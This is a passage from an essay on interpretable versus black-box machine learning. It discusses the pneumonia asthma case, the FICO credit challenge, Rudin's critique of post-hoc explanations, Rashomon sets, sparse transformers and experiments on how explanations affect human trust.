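The fitting program builds the curves from many small decision trees. It first finds the best model without pairs, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how much each would improve it. Caruana and colleagues kept the best ten, for 56 terms in all. They fitted the model 100 times on different random samples of the training patients to show on each graph how much the curve varied.

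On the 4,352 test patients, the model had an AUC of 0.858, or 0.854 without the pairs. LogitBoost and random forests, two black-box methods that combine many decision trees, reached 0.849 and 0.846, and logistic regression reached 0.843. The comparison included no neural network, although Caruana said in 2017 that the new model was as accurate as the best ones from the 1990s. These differences are small and come from one dataset, so they don't settle whether readable models lose accuracy in general.

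The graph for asthma immediately showed the old pattern. An expert can correct it by deleting the term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the model's average prediction for them.

Choosing the right correction is harder than finding the mistake. In the invented hospital, the asthma term is about −0.75, the difference in log odds between a 10 per cent risk and a 5 per cent risk. If a doctor deletes it, the model predicts a risk of about 10 per cent for asthmatics, which is enough to keep them in hospital but still half their real risk at home. To reach 20 per cent she would have to set the term to about +0.8, and she can't get that number from the records. The doctors' two explanations also call for different corrections, because asthmatics who are sent home lose the benefit of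 intensive care but keep the benefit of having come early.

Asthma also affects the prediction in more than one place. One of the 46 findings is the number of diseases a patient has, and asthma counts towards it, so editing only the asthma graph leaves part of the effect in the model. Deleting asthma from the data can also leave some of the effect, because a model could use other findings, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, to recognise many of the asthmatics. Caruana and colleagues had listed removing the variable as one possible repair for the network, but by 2017 Caruana thought it wouldn't solve the problem. He preferred to keep such variables so that people could see their effect and correct it.

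The new model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease and patients with a history of chest pain. In 2015 Caruana and his colleagues suspected a problem like the one with asthma, and wrote that the model's terms for these conditions needed further investigation and probably repair. In 2017 Caruana added heart disease as a third example. He thought the reason was probably the same as with asthma, that these patients get care sooner and get more of it. The rule learner had produced no such rules about chest pain or heart disease, so if he was right, the team had been wise to worry about unknown faults in the network.

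### What a trial would have cost

A defender of LeCun's position can say that the hospital should run a trial of what it intends to do, as a drug company would, instead of relying on a held-out test. Cooper and colleagues had already considered this. They thought the ideal study would randomly assign patients to home or hospital, but that it would be unethical because it would send some very ill people home. They suggested giving the model to some randomly chosen doctors, then checking whether those doctors' patients did at least as well as other patients and whether more of them stayed at home.

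In the invented hospital, such a trial could catch the fault, but the number of extra deaths would depend on what the researchers count. If the doctors always followed the model and it changed nothing for patients without asthma, the overall death rate would rise from 9.5 to 11 per cent. Researchers who compared only total deaths would need about 6,400 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise. About 640 patients in the group treated with the model would have asthma, and 96 more of them would die than if they had gone to intensive care.

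If the researchers count asthmatics separately, they can find the fault much sooner. Suppose they stop if seven of the first 50 asthmatics sent home die. They would have about a 90 per cent chance of stopping if the true death rate were 20 per cent, and would stop by mistake in only about one trial in 85 if it were 5 per cent. But they have to think of asthma first. They could keep a separate count for every disease in the records, though this would cause more false alarms, and they couldn't do it for every combination of findings.

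Doctors in the trial might also ignore the model and admit asthmatics anyway. The trial would then find no harm, but the fault would remain and could hurt patients once staff trusted the model enough to follow it.

An easier first stage is to run the model silently, recording its advice while doctors treat patients as usual. This harms nobody and does not require an interpretable model. In the hypothetical hospital, the researchers would soon notice that the model recommended sending home nearly all the asthmatics whom the doctors were putting in intensive care. However, the project's purpose was to find patients whom doctors were admitting unnecessarily, so a disagreement could mean either that the model was wrong or that it had found such patients. Somebody would still have to ask the doctors why they treated asthmatics differently.

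The pneumonia team had also planned a clinical trial, but they refused to include the network in it. In effect, they used readability to decide what was safe enough to try on people, as drug companies use animal tests. LeCun's account of careful testing allows for such a stage.

Doctors did get a readable tool for this decision. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) sorts patients into five risk classes, using a rule derived from 14,199 inpatients, almost certainly the same people. The rule neither adds nor subtracts points for asthma, which is much like deleting the asthma term from an additive model. Researchers later tested the rule in studies with 6,773 patients at 36 sites in five countries and found that it improved care.

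### What a causal analysis would have shown

Someone could also have found the problem before training any model, by asking why the patients in the records were treated as they were. Asthma leads doctors to give more care, more care lowers the risk of death, and the hospital wants to use the model to decide who gets care, so the recorded deaths don't show how asthmatics would do at home. A researcher needs to know how doctors treat asthma to reason this way, but can do it without reading a model.

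Ambrosino and colleagues warned in 1995 that every patient in the pneumonia data had been in hospital, and that any model trained on it relies on the assumption that low-risk patients would do no worse at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption two years later. If the doctors' explanation is right, the assumption is false for the asthmatics. Both papers identified the general weakness, but neither named a group of patients it endangered.

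Researchers would have had difficulty identifying asthma from the general weakness by reasoning alone. Doctors respond to fever, confusion, low blood pressure and most of the other findings, so a causal diagram would have made nearly all 46 suspect. The rule learner singled out asthma, where treatment had apparently been so effective that a dangerous condition was associated with lower risk.

Cooper and colleagues included methods designed to discover causes from data. One of these indicated that factors missing from the records were affecting the results. The researchers wanted predictions, so they used its output to choose variables for a logistic regression and didn't pursue the missing factors, which could have been almost anything, including treatment.

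Causal analysis can't supply information that nobody collected, either. The project's next dataset was more complete. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used records of 2,287 patients from five institutions, some treated in hospital and some at home, including how each was doing after 30 days. Such records can show how risky it is to send asthmatics home, provided that doctors sent home some who were as ill as those they admitted. If doctors sent home only the mild cases, the comparison will again be misleading.

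A neural network was the best of the 11 models in that study. Cooper, Caruana and colleagues concluded that even small gains in accuracy are worth seeking for such a common and expensive disease, but said their estimates of the benefit needed further validation. The group evidently did not consider neural networks useless in medicine, even though it had decided against using one on patients.

### What people notice when they read a model

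An expert who reads a model has to recognise that something in it is odd, so she may find only the faults she would have expected anyway. The asthma rule suggests that experts can do somewhat better. Caruana remarked that nobody needs medical training to question it, yet a team that included pneumonia specialists apparently hadn't thought of the problem until they saw the rule. The chest pain finding is weaker evidence, because by 2015 the researchers already knew what kind of mistake to look for.

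The graph for heart rate also surprised Caruana and colleagues. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and when they investigated, they found that the data contained no patients in that range because the database recorded every normal heart rate as zero. They discovered this peculiarity by reading the model, but they could also have learned of it from a 1997 footnote in which Cooper and colleagues explained that normal and missing values were both coded as zero.

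The graphs would not have shown another problem in the 1997 data. The hospitals had recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours, when treatment had already begun, whereas a doctor deciding whether to admit someone has only the first results. The test patients' findings came from the same 48 hours, so the test couldn't reveal the difference, and people could find it only by reading how the hospitals had collected the data. For the later dataset, the researchers used the first values available.

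Even an odd-looking graph is hard to interpret. In the graph for age, risk jumped at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the first jump might come from retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second from doctors treating the very old differently, though they thought the second might also be an accident of the model. They suspected that a drop above 100 came from overfitting to a small number of patients, but also noted that people who live that long may be unusually healthy. They warned that the graphs show correlations and that adding or removing a variable could change them. Lipton's worry about plausible justifications applies here, because an expert can think of a reason for almost any jump or drop.

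She is even less likely to question a graph that matches her expectations. Cancer raised the predicted risk, as any doctor would expect. But if doctors had often withheld intensive care from patients with advanced cancer, the recorded death rate would be higher than it needed to be, and the model would overestimate the risk. Unlike the asthma error, this one would point in the expected direction, so no one would have a reason to question it.

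Size also limits how much of a model people can inspect. The rule learner's models in the 1997 study contained 204 rules on average. For a second problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 195,901 patients and 3,956 findings. It had more than 4,000 terms. Their paper showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, and didn't try to examine the rest. That is a sensible way to explain a prediction, but a dangerous term that lowers predicted risk, as asthma did, would never appear among the six.

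The researchers could also have tested the pneumonia network without examining its internal workings, by changing its inputs as the bank's explanation program did. If they had changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in a thousand patient records and the predicted risk had fallen on average, they would have known that the network treated asthma as protective. They could have repeated this for each finding and shown the results to the doctors. Caruana doesn't mention such a check in his accounts.

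This possibility weakens the case for inherently interpretable models more than it weakens the case for interpretability, because the check's results would be a post-hoc explanation that an expert would still have to look at. They would also be less complete than the additive model's graphs. In a network, asthma might lower the predicted risk for young patients and raise it for old ones, and the average could hide both effects. In the additive model, the graphs for asthma and for any pairs that include it show everything the model does directly with asthma.

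All of this works because each input is a named finding. A network that analyzes X-rays takes in pixels, and a graph of one pixel's contribution would mean nothing to a doctor. In 2024 researchers at Dartmouth trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The networks did better than chance, apparently by picking up differences between clinics, machines and groups of patients. The researchers knew something was wrong because the question was absurd. If the question had been sensible, the networks could have used the same shortcuts and passed a test on held-out X-rays from the same clinics.

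The following year, researchers at Microsoft tested large AI models on medical questions that came with images. The models often answered correctly even after the researchers removed the images. This is the kind of hidden fault that worried Caruana, since a good score had suggested that the models could interpret the images. But the researchers exposed it with a better test, without having to examine the models' inner workings.

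### Simard and machine teaching

Simard had a different reason for wanting models that people can understand, which concerned the work of building them. He may have put it differently on stage, but five months before the debate, he, Amershi and colleagues argued in *Machine Teaching* (2017) that there are too few machine-learning experts to build all the models that organisations want. They proposed making it easy for many more people to teach machines, including people who know a subject well but don't know how the learning algorithms work.

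Most machine learning research aims to improve the learner, the algorithm that turns examples into a model. Simard and colleagues proposed a discipline for making the teacher more effective, based on the principles of software engineering. Programmers divide a large program into parts and test each one separately, so they can trace a mistake to the part that caused it and repair that part without changing the rest.

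A doctor who taught the pneumonia model in this way might divide the problem into two parts, one estimating how ill a patient is on arrival and the other estimating how much hospital care would help. She could test the parts separately, and to test the second she would have to ask what care the patients in the records had received. With a single network, she would see only the final risk. If it were wrong, she could retrain the network with more examples, but she couldn't tell which part of its calculation to correct.

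People can only divide a problem this way if they know what the parts are. Nobody can list all the steps by which a person recognises a face, and neural networks overtook earlier vision programs partly because engineers stopped designing the steps by hand. More examples also fix many of a network's mistakes, but they wouldn't have fixed the pneumonia network, because every new patient with asthma in the records would have had the same intensive care. A doctor who knew about this care had to be able to put that knowledge into the model herself.

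## Whether accuracy has to be traded for interpretability

When LeCun said that he would rather have good predictions than an interpretable model, he assumed that people have to choose between them. Caruana, his opponent, mostly agreed. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, the abstract of a talk Caruana gave in 2018, repeated his view from before the debate that the most accurate models are usually hard to understand. It added that the most intelligible models, such as logistic regression and small decision trees, are usually less accurate. Caruana disagreed with LeCun about the consequences, because he thought the trade-off limits how accurate a model people can safely use in health care.

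Caruana's own results gave some reason to doubt that the trade-off is necessary, since his additive model of the pneumonia patients had scored slightly higher than two black-box methods. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict.

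On paper, some loss looks unavoidable. A training program searches a set of possible models for one that makes few errors, and anyone who wants a readable model has to restrict the search. In one of Rudin's examples, the program looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when doing so removes at least one error per hundred training cases. The best model under this restriction can't make fewer errors on the training data than the best unrestricted model, but it can make fewer on new data, because an unrestricted model may also fit chance patterns that won't recur. In a survey of interpretable machine learning, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) accept that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. But they deny that there is scientific evidence of a general loss from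 interpretability, since a model can be interpretable in many ways other than being small. So the disagreement is about how large the loss is, and on what kinds of data.

### The credit challenge

On the day of the debate, the symposium's organisers launched a contest that became a test case. NeurIPS announced it as a source of new benchmarks to encourage people to develop interpretable learning algorithms. The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces the best-known American credit score, supplied data on about 10,000 people who had applied for a line of credit secured on their homes. Entrants used 23 numbers about each applicant to predict whether that person would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half did, so guessing would be right about half the time.

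Accounts of the instructions differ. Rudin wrote that the organisers told entrants to create a black box and explain it afterwards. FICO described the task as creating models with both high accuracy and explainability. Rudin's own team wrote more cautiously, in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), that the guidelines called for explanations but not necessarily for a model that is interpretable as a whole. The team's account is probably the most accurate, and it would mean that their readable entry was unusual but within the rules.

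The team entered a readable model because each of the 23 numbers already meant something to a lender, and they expected most methods to do about equally well on data like that. Their model divides the numbers among ten small models, each covering one subject, such as late payments or the length of the applicant's credit history. Each small model assigns points. For example, an applicant whose "external risk estimate" (an existing summary of credit risk, on which higher is safer) is below 64 gets 1.799 points, and one with an estimate of 81 or more gets −1.094. The small model adds a constant and converts the total into a probability of default, which is 81.9 per cent for the first applicant. The full model then converts a weighted sum of the ten probabilities into a final probability of default. Lenders had long built scores by hand in much the same way.

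FICO also required that predicted risk never rise when certain measures, such as the external risk estimate, improve. The team ensured this by giving the model four thresholds for that estimate, at 64, 71, 76 and 81, and allowing it to add but not subtract risk points for falling below each one. An applicant at 60 gets the points for all four thresholds, while one at 73 gets only those for 76 and 81.

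In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared the model with many others. They trained each model on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, doing this ten times with a different tenth held out each time. They gave the other methods the data in two forms, as the original numbers and as the yes-or-no thresholds that the readable model used.

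| Method | Accuracy with thresholds | Accuracy with original numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Readable two-layer model | 73.8% | – |
| XGBoost (many combined trees) | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Best neural network | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Single decision tree | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 67.9% |

The readable model beat XGBoost by six applicants in a thousand, but its accuracy varied by about two percentage points from one tenth of the data to another, so this is a tie. XGBoost gained more than two points from the thresholds, which is a little odd because a tree chooses its own and shouldn't need the team's. Perhaps the coarse ranges stopped the trees from fitting noise, but more careful tuning might have done the same. The middle column is the fairer comparison, because the black boxes in the last column may have been weaker than they had to be.

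Skeptric's *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* raises this kind of doubt about Rudin's evidence in general. The blogger wrote that most of it comes from her own group, that he didn't know how strong the rival models were, and that interpretable models don't feature in ordinary machine-learning competitions. He added that one didn't even win the interpretability competition. This last point is weaker than it looks. FICO gave Rudin's team a separate recognition award, and first place went to a team from IBM, but the IBM researchers had published a method for building short lists of rules and apparently used it for their entry. If so, the winning model was interpretable too. First place also didn't depend on accuracy alone. FICO says the winning team scored highest on how useful its explanations were to a data scientist who couldn't see the model's prediction, and on how long they took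 to go through.

The absence of readable models from ordinary competitions is better evidence that they are usually less accurate. But competitors often win by a fraction of a percentage point, so it doesn't show that the difference is large enough to matter to a bank.

### The surgeon and the robot

In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin (2019) described the prize event, which took place in Montreal in December 2018, a year after LeCun and Caruana's debate. Before the winners were known, the hosts asked the audience to imagine having cancer and needing an operation. A human surgeon could explain everything about the operation but had a 15 per cent chance of killing the patient. A robot had a 2 per cent chance of failure, but nobody could ask it anything or find out how it made its decisions. All but one of the voters chose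 the robot.

Rudin and Radin objected that nobody had explained why the robot had to be a black box. The audience had just heard the trade-off presented as fact, at the award ceremony for a contest in which an interpretable model had matched the accuracy of the black boxes.

The vote was sensible as a choice between those two surgeons. Thirteen extra deaths in a hundred operations is a lot to accept in exchange for an explanation, and, as Lipton pointed out, a human surgeon's account of her own decisions is post-hoc anyway. But the voters were given the 2 per cent figure, which is the hardest number to get. In real life somebody would have to establish it by testing, and the pneumonia network would have looked safer in a test than it was. Rudin, Chen and colleagues mention a model used in fertility treatment whose reported AUC was too high because the test included many obvious cases.

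They answer that the dilemma disappears once someone builds an interpretable robotic surgeon. Nobody has, but they argue from research with images that it should be possible. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, raised a similar dilemma on Twitter in February 2020. He asked whether people would make an AI surgeon illegal if it had a cure rate of 90 per cent and a human surgeon had a rate of 80 per cent. His question still needs an answer as long as no interpretable robotic surgeon exists.

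### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Many people hoped to avoid the choice by keeping the black box and adding a post-hoc explanation. Caruana was open to this, and in the 2018 talk he promised to show how to learn what a deep network has learned by training an intelligible model to imitate it. Rudin thinks relying on such explanations is a mistake when a decision seriously affects someone's life.

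Her main argument is that such explanations must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matched the black box in every case, people could discard the black box and use the explanation instead. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, a loan officer who reads one explanation can't tell whether it is among the 10 per cent that don't match. Even if every prediction matched, that wouldn't show that the explanation used the same reasons as the black box.

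Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses only those could produce the same pattern. Rudin claims that ProPublica's model couldn't show how COMPAS works, though she doesn't claim to know that COMPAS is fair.

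Explanations can also be true and nearly useless. A saliency map colours the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the map for "husky" looks almost the same as the map for "flute". The maps show which parts of the picture the network used, but not how it used them. Credit agencies also give confusing explanations. Chen and colleagues describe a customer who might be told in the same report that using little credit is good and that having fewer than five accounts makes her look risky. She can't tell from this whether to borrow more or less.

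Finally, a complicated model is easier to misuse. COMPAS can require more than 130 answers about a defendant. If clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake. The three rules in Rudin's alternative predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Dressel and Farid (2018) independently found a similar result in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*. COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time, and a formula that used only age and number of earlier convictions was right about 67 per cent of the time.

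COMPAS is an imperfect example of the trade-off, though. Experts designed it by hand, and it is a black box because it is secret. Rudin says that people could probably read it if the company published it. The comparison shows that courts are using a more complex model than they need, but it is weaker evidence of what a neural network could do with the same records.

Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation is strongest when someone uses the explanation to justify a decision about a person. Engineers looking for faults can use an unreliable method because they can check its results. One of Rudin's examples is a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", printed on images from mobile scanners. Heat maps much like the ones she criticises helped the researchers notice this.

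Rudin made two proposals for high-stakes decisions. The first would bar organisations from using a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The second, weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same problem. The second is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on who is right about the trade-off, and it would gradually produce the evidence to settle that question.

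### Why so many models tie

Suppose the bank's network gets 1,800 of its 2,000 held-back loans right and a readable model gets 1,790. If they disagree on 100 loans, the network is right on 55 of them and the readable model on 45. Two equally good models would differ by at least 10 loans about one time in three, so the bank has no good reason to think the network is better.

The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. Researchers now use "Rashomon set" to mean all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's. Rudin argues that when this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. She expects large sets to be common because many different methods reach similar scores on the same data.

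Tables of meaningful numbers tend to have large Rashomon sets partly because the outcomes are noisy. Two applicants may have the same 23 numbers, yet one loses her job and defaults while the other repays, so no model can be right about both. The best models of the FICO data misclassified a quarter of the applicants, and much of that error is probably unavoidable. Once a model has captured the few strong patterns, a more complicated one can add little accuracy.

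This makes a readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one, and someone still has to find it. Finding the best short list of rules is computationally hard, though Rudin's group did it for the Broward County data in under a minute. Large Rashomon sets are also awkward for applicants, since 100 people in the bank's case would get a different answer depending on which of two equally good models the bank chose.

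Evidence from outside Rudin's group mostly supports her view of tabular data. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 medical studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning. They found no average difference in AUC in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. Machine learning did better only in the 137 comparisons with a higher risk. Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tuned seven kinds of additive model and seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. In lending, *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (2021) describes new readable models that appear to break the trade-off, but it relies on Rudin for the claim that black boxes are probably no more accurate.

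Rudin adds that reading a model can raise accuracy. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included accounting data from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the methods differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them. This is a good reason to build a readable model first. But once the data are clean, anyone can train a black box on them too, so it doesn't follow that the readable model is the one to use.

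A newer kind of black box has made it less certain that readable models can match black boxes in accuracy. Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a network called TabPFN on millions of artificial tables, so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* reports that in 2.8 seconds TabPFN outperformed a combination of the best earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. It was designed for tables of up to 10,000 rows, about the size of FICO's. In 2025 other researchers started TabArena, a public ranking of methods on 51 datasets. In its first results, the additive models related to Caruana's placed below TabPFN and the leading tree methods, though well above linear models. Ranks don't measure how much accuracy a bank would lose by choosing a readable model, and on noisy data the difference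 may still be tiny. But it is no longer safe to assume that all methods do about equally well, so anyone who wants a readable model should compare it with one of these networks.

Caruana helped to develop GAMformer (2024), which combines the two. It is a network of the same general kind, but it produces an additive model for each new table. A doctor can read that model's curves and object to them, even though nobody can read the network that produced them.

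### Images and language

Individual pixels mean nothing on their own, so a readable model of images has to build its own meaningful parts, and deep networks became dominant because they do this so well. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built an additive model of images, a network that processes small patches of a picture separately and adds up the evidence from each, so that people can see how much every patch contributed. With patches 33 pixels wide, its first five guesses included the right answer for 87.6 per cent of pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, compared with about 93 per cent for an ordinary network of similar design. People still can't see how the network evaluates a single patch.

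Rudin's group has a method that loses less accuracy. Its network compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, and might call a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The network calculates its answer from these comparisons, so it needs no separate explanation. On bird photographs, this reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. Rudin, Chen and colleagues conclude from such work that even the hardest image benchmarks don't require a black box.

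Whether accuracy has to be traded for interpretability depends partly on what counts as interpretable. They define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, chosen for each field, that make it easier to understand. The bird network meets that definition, but it still relies on a deep network to compute which parts resemble each other. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that compressing an image file, which people hardly notice, could change those results. The readable step comes last, after a long calculation nobody can follow. Someone checking for hidden faults, as the pneumonia team did, would learn much less from this model than from an additive one.

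Language is harder still. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2025) measured the trade-off directly. A transformer is the kind of network behind current language models, and normally almost all of its units are connected. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models), which left each unit with only a few connections for a person to trace.

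The researchers could then trace how the network did some simple tasks from start to finish. In Python, for example, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with one. One unit in the network detects that a quotation has begun, another records which mark opened it, and a later step copies that record to where the text ends. The network could still do the task when the researchers removed everything else, but failed when they removed these few connections. The sparse models used circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

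In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made it easier to understand but worse at predicting. Larger networks improved on both counts, but the researchers couldn't yet keep them understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one of equal ability. Gao told MIT Technology Review that their model was at most about as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Because of the extra computing, no company will build its main product this way, which is one reason safety researchers mostly study models that are already trained.

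Less ambitious designs lose less performance. In 2023 researchers at Stanford built Backpack, a language model that gives each word several fixed meanings and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. It needed 170 million parameters to match an ordinary model with 124 million. People can inspect and edit the meanings, but an ordinary transformer sets how much weight each one gets. In February 2026 Guide Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, released Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters and makes most of its predictions through a layer of concepts that users can inspect and adjust. The company says the model has about 90 per cent of the ability of comparable models. No independent group appears to have confirmed that figure or tested whether people who read the concepts can predict what the model will do.

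## Trust and accountability as reasons for explanation

The bank's loan officer and an applicant the bank has refused may both ask how the network works, but for different purposes. The officer has to decide whether to follow a prediction, and if she knew how the network reached 0.41, she might notice when to ignore it. The applicant wants a reason for the refusal so that she can correct a mistake in her records or object that the reason is unfair. She would still have a claim to a reason if a large trial had found that the network hardly ever errs, because the trial would concern applicants in general rather than her own case.

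On the officer's side, people often confuse two claims. One is that people won't use a system they can't understand, which is a prediction about their behaviour. The other is that they shouldn't rely on such a system, even if they are willing to. An explanation that makes the officer accept more predictions overcomes the reluctance to use the system, but it increases misplaced reliance if those predictions are wrong.

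Caruana argued for a version of the second claim on stage, saying that doctors shouldn't rely on a model whose faults nobody can see. The abstract of his 2018 talk lists trust last, after understanding, validating and editing the model. In the written accounts of the debate, none of the four speakers argues that users would reject opaque models, or that people affected by a decision are owed reasons. But these accounts are very short and leave out most of what is on the video, so one of them may have made either argument.

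Both ideas also came up elsewhere in the symposium. NeurIPS's description of the event named AI ethics and human-computer interaction among the fields with a stake in interpretability, and the NeurIPS proceedings include work on justifying decisions and on auditing black-box models. Krakovna gave a different reason in her report for the Future of Life Institute. She wrote that people want interpretability partly because systems are fallible, and that it would matter less if they never made mistakes. An infallible system would make it matter less to the loan officer, but not to the applicant. Nigam Shah thought testing was enough for most medical models, but he made an exception for decisions like the one the applicant faces.

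### What the doctor won't accept

*The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017), a paper for the symposium, replied to an imaginary researcher whose network recognises cancer. He says he can't just pass its answer to a doctor, because the doctor will demand to know why. Lipton thought this discomfort was justified, but that it gave researchers no definite problem to solve. They hadn't asked exactly what the doctor refuses to accept, what she wants instead, or whether any technique could provide it.

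Some demands for explanation are impossible to meet. People may object to a lending program because it doesn't know what a loan is. No explanation can prove that it does, because the program only learns to match inputs with outcomes. Lipton also thought people blamed neural networks for faults shared by all models that learn this way. A linear model can't tell a cause from a coincidence either, so replacing the network with one doesn't help a doctor who wants to know about causes. The pneumonia team's logistic regression, for example, had learned the asthma rule too.

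Lipton complained that machine-learning researchers invoked doctors, judges and lenders without consulting them. He contrasted this with a workshop at New York University's law school that year, where people from medicine, policing, journalism and lending took part. Engineers can build a program to sort ripe fruit from unripe without studying the fruit trade because everyone agrees on the task, but nobody had agreed on what an explanation should do. Technical conferences gave researchers little reason to find out, since new algorithms were easier to publish than papers questioning their purpose.

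His own paper didn't report what doctors want, but Tonekaboni and colleagues (2019) asked intensive care and emergency clinicians about this for *What Clinicians Want*. The clinicians wanted to know which of a patient's findings had driven a prediction and for which patients the model tends to do badly. Only the first request concerns how the model works, and the hospital can meet the second with a better test of the model.

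### Readable models and large mistakes

Jenn Wortman Vaughan, who spoke at the symposium, and Hanna Wallach, who sat on its afternoon panel (NIPS, *Panel discussion*, 2017), belonged to a Microsoft group that tested whether a readable model helps the people who use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reported four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, with hypotheses registered beforehand.

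Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to five groups. Two groups could see the model's weights and two saw only its predictions. In each pair, one group had a model with two inputs and the other had a model with eight. The fifth group had no model. Because the models' rounded predictions agreed by design on nearly all the apartments, any difference between the first four groups came from how the model was presented.

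For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could read the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so it was simulatable in Lipton's sense. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people followed those of the eight-input black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

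The researchers showed participants two unusual apartments last. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, whose two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. People with a model gave higher estimates for this apartment than people without one. Those who could read the model's weights, and so could see what was inflating the price, stayed closer to its prediction than those who couldn't. The results were less consistent for the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

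In the second experiment, with 750 people, the researchers cut the prices to a tenth in case New York prices had confused participants, and they got the same result. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before learning that there was a model, and those who could see the model's weights then corrected its mistake as well as everyone else did. The researchers suspected that a display full of numbers had distracted people from the apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned half of the 800 participants that the mix of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among participants who got no warning, those who could see the weights again did worse than the others. The researchers found no significant difference among those who were warned.

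The harm was modest: based on the published test statistics, the difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and about a third in the second and fourth. The participants were members of the public who received a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 regardless of their accuracy, and they all used one kind of model. Experienced loan officers might do better. Still, anyone who expects a readable model to protect its users from its mistakes has to explain why these participants didn't notice a mistake printed in front of them.

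The experiments are weaker evidence against Caruana's argument. The doctors in the pneumonia case examined the rules before anyone used them on a patient, and they were looking for problems. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did much the same when they designed their test. They saw that the model gave bathrooms too much weight for some apartments, and they constructed an apartment that would expose the error. They said this would have been harder with a black box. Reading the model helped the people who inspected it in advance, but not those who had to price one apartment after another.

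### Trust and accuracy

Many organisations assume that people have to understand a model to trust it. In *Trust in AI* (2022), Max Shen collects examples of this assumption from Google, an American standards laboratory and a medical journal. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Explainability is therefore associated with about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the figure mostly reflects what people say about a system rather than what they do with its advice.

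More trust is useful only when the advice is trustworthy. Suppose the loan officer and the network each judge 100 applications. Both are right on 65 and both are wrong on 10. Only the network is right on another 15, and only the officer is right on the remaining 10. The officer alone gets 75 right. She would get 80 right if she always accepted the network's answer, and 90 if she always knew which answer to accept when they disagreed.

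She now sees the network's answers and can change her mind. She accepts 10 of the 15 good corrections and resists 6 of the 10 bad ones, which gives her 65 + 10 + 6 = 81 correct decisions. The bank then adds explanations, which she finds convincing. She trusts the network more and accepts 13 of the good corrections, but she resists only 3 of the bad ones, so she still makes 81 correct decisions.

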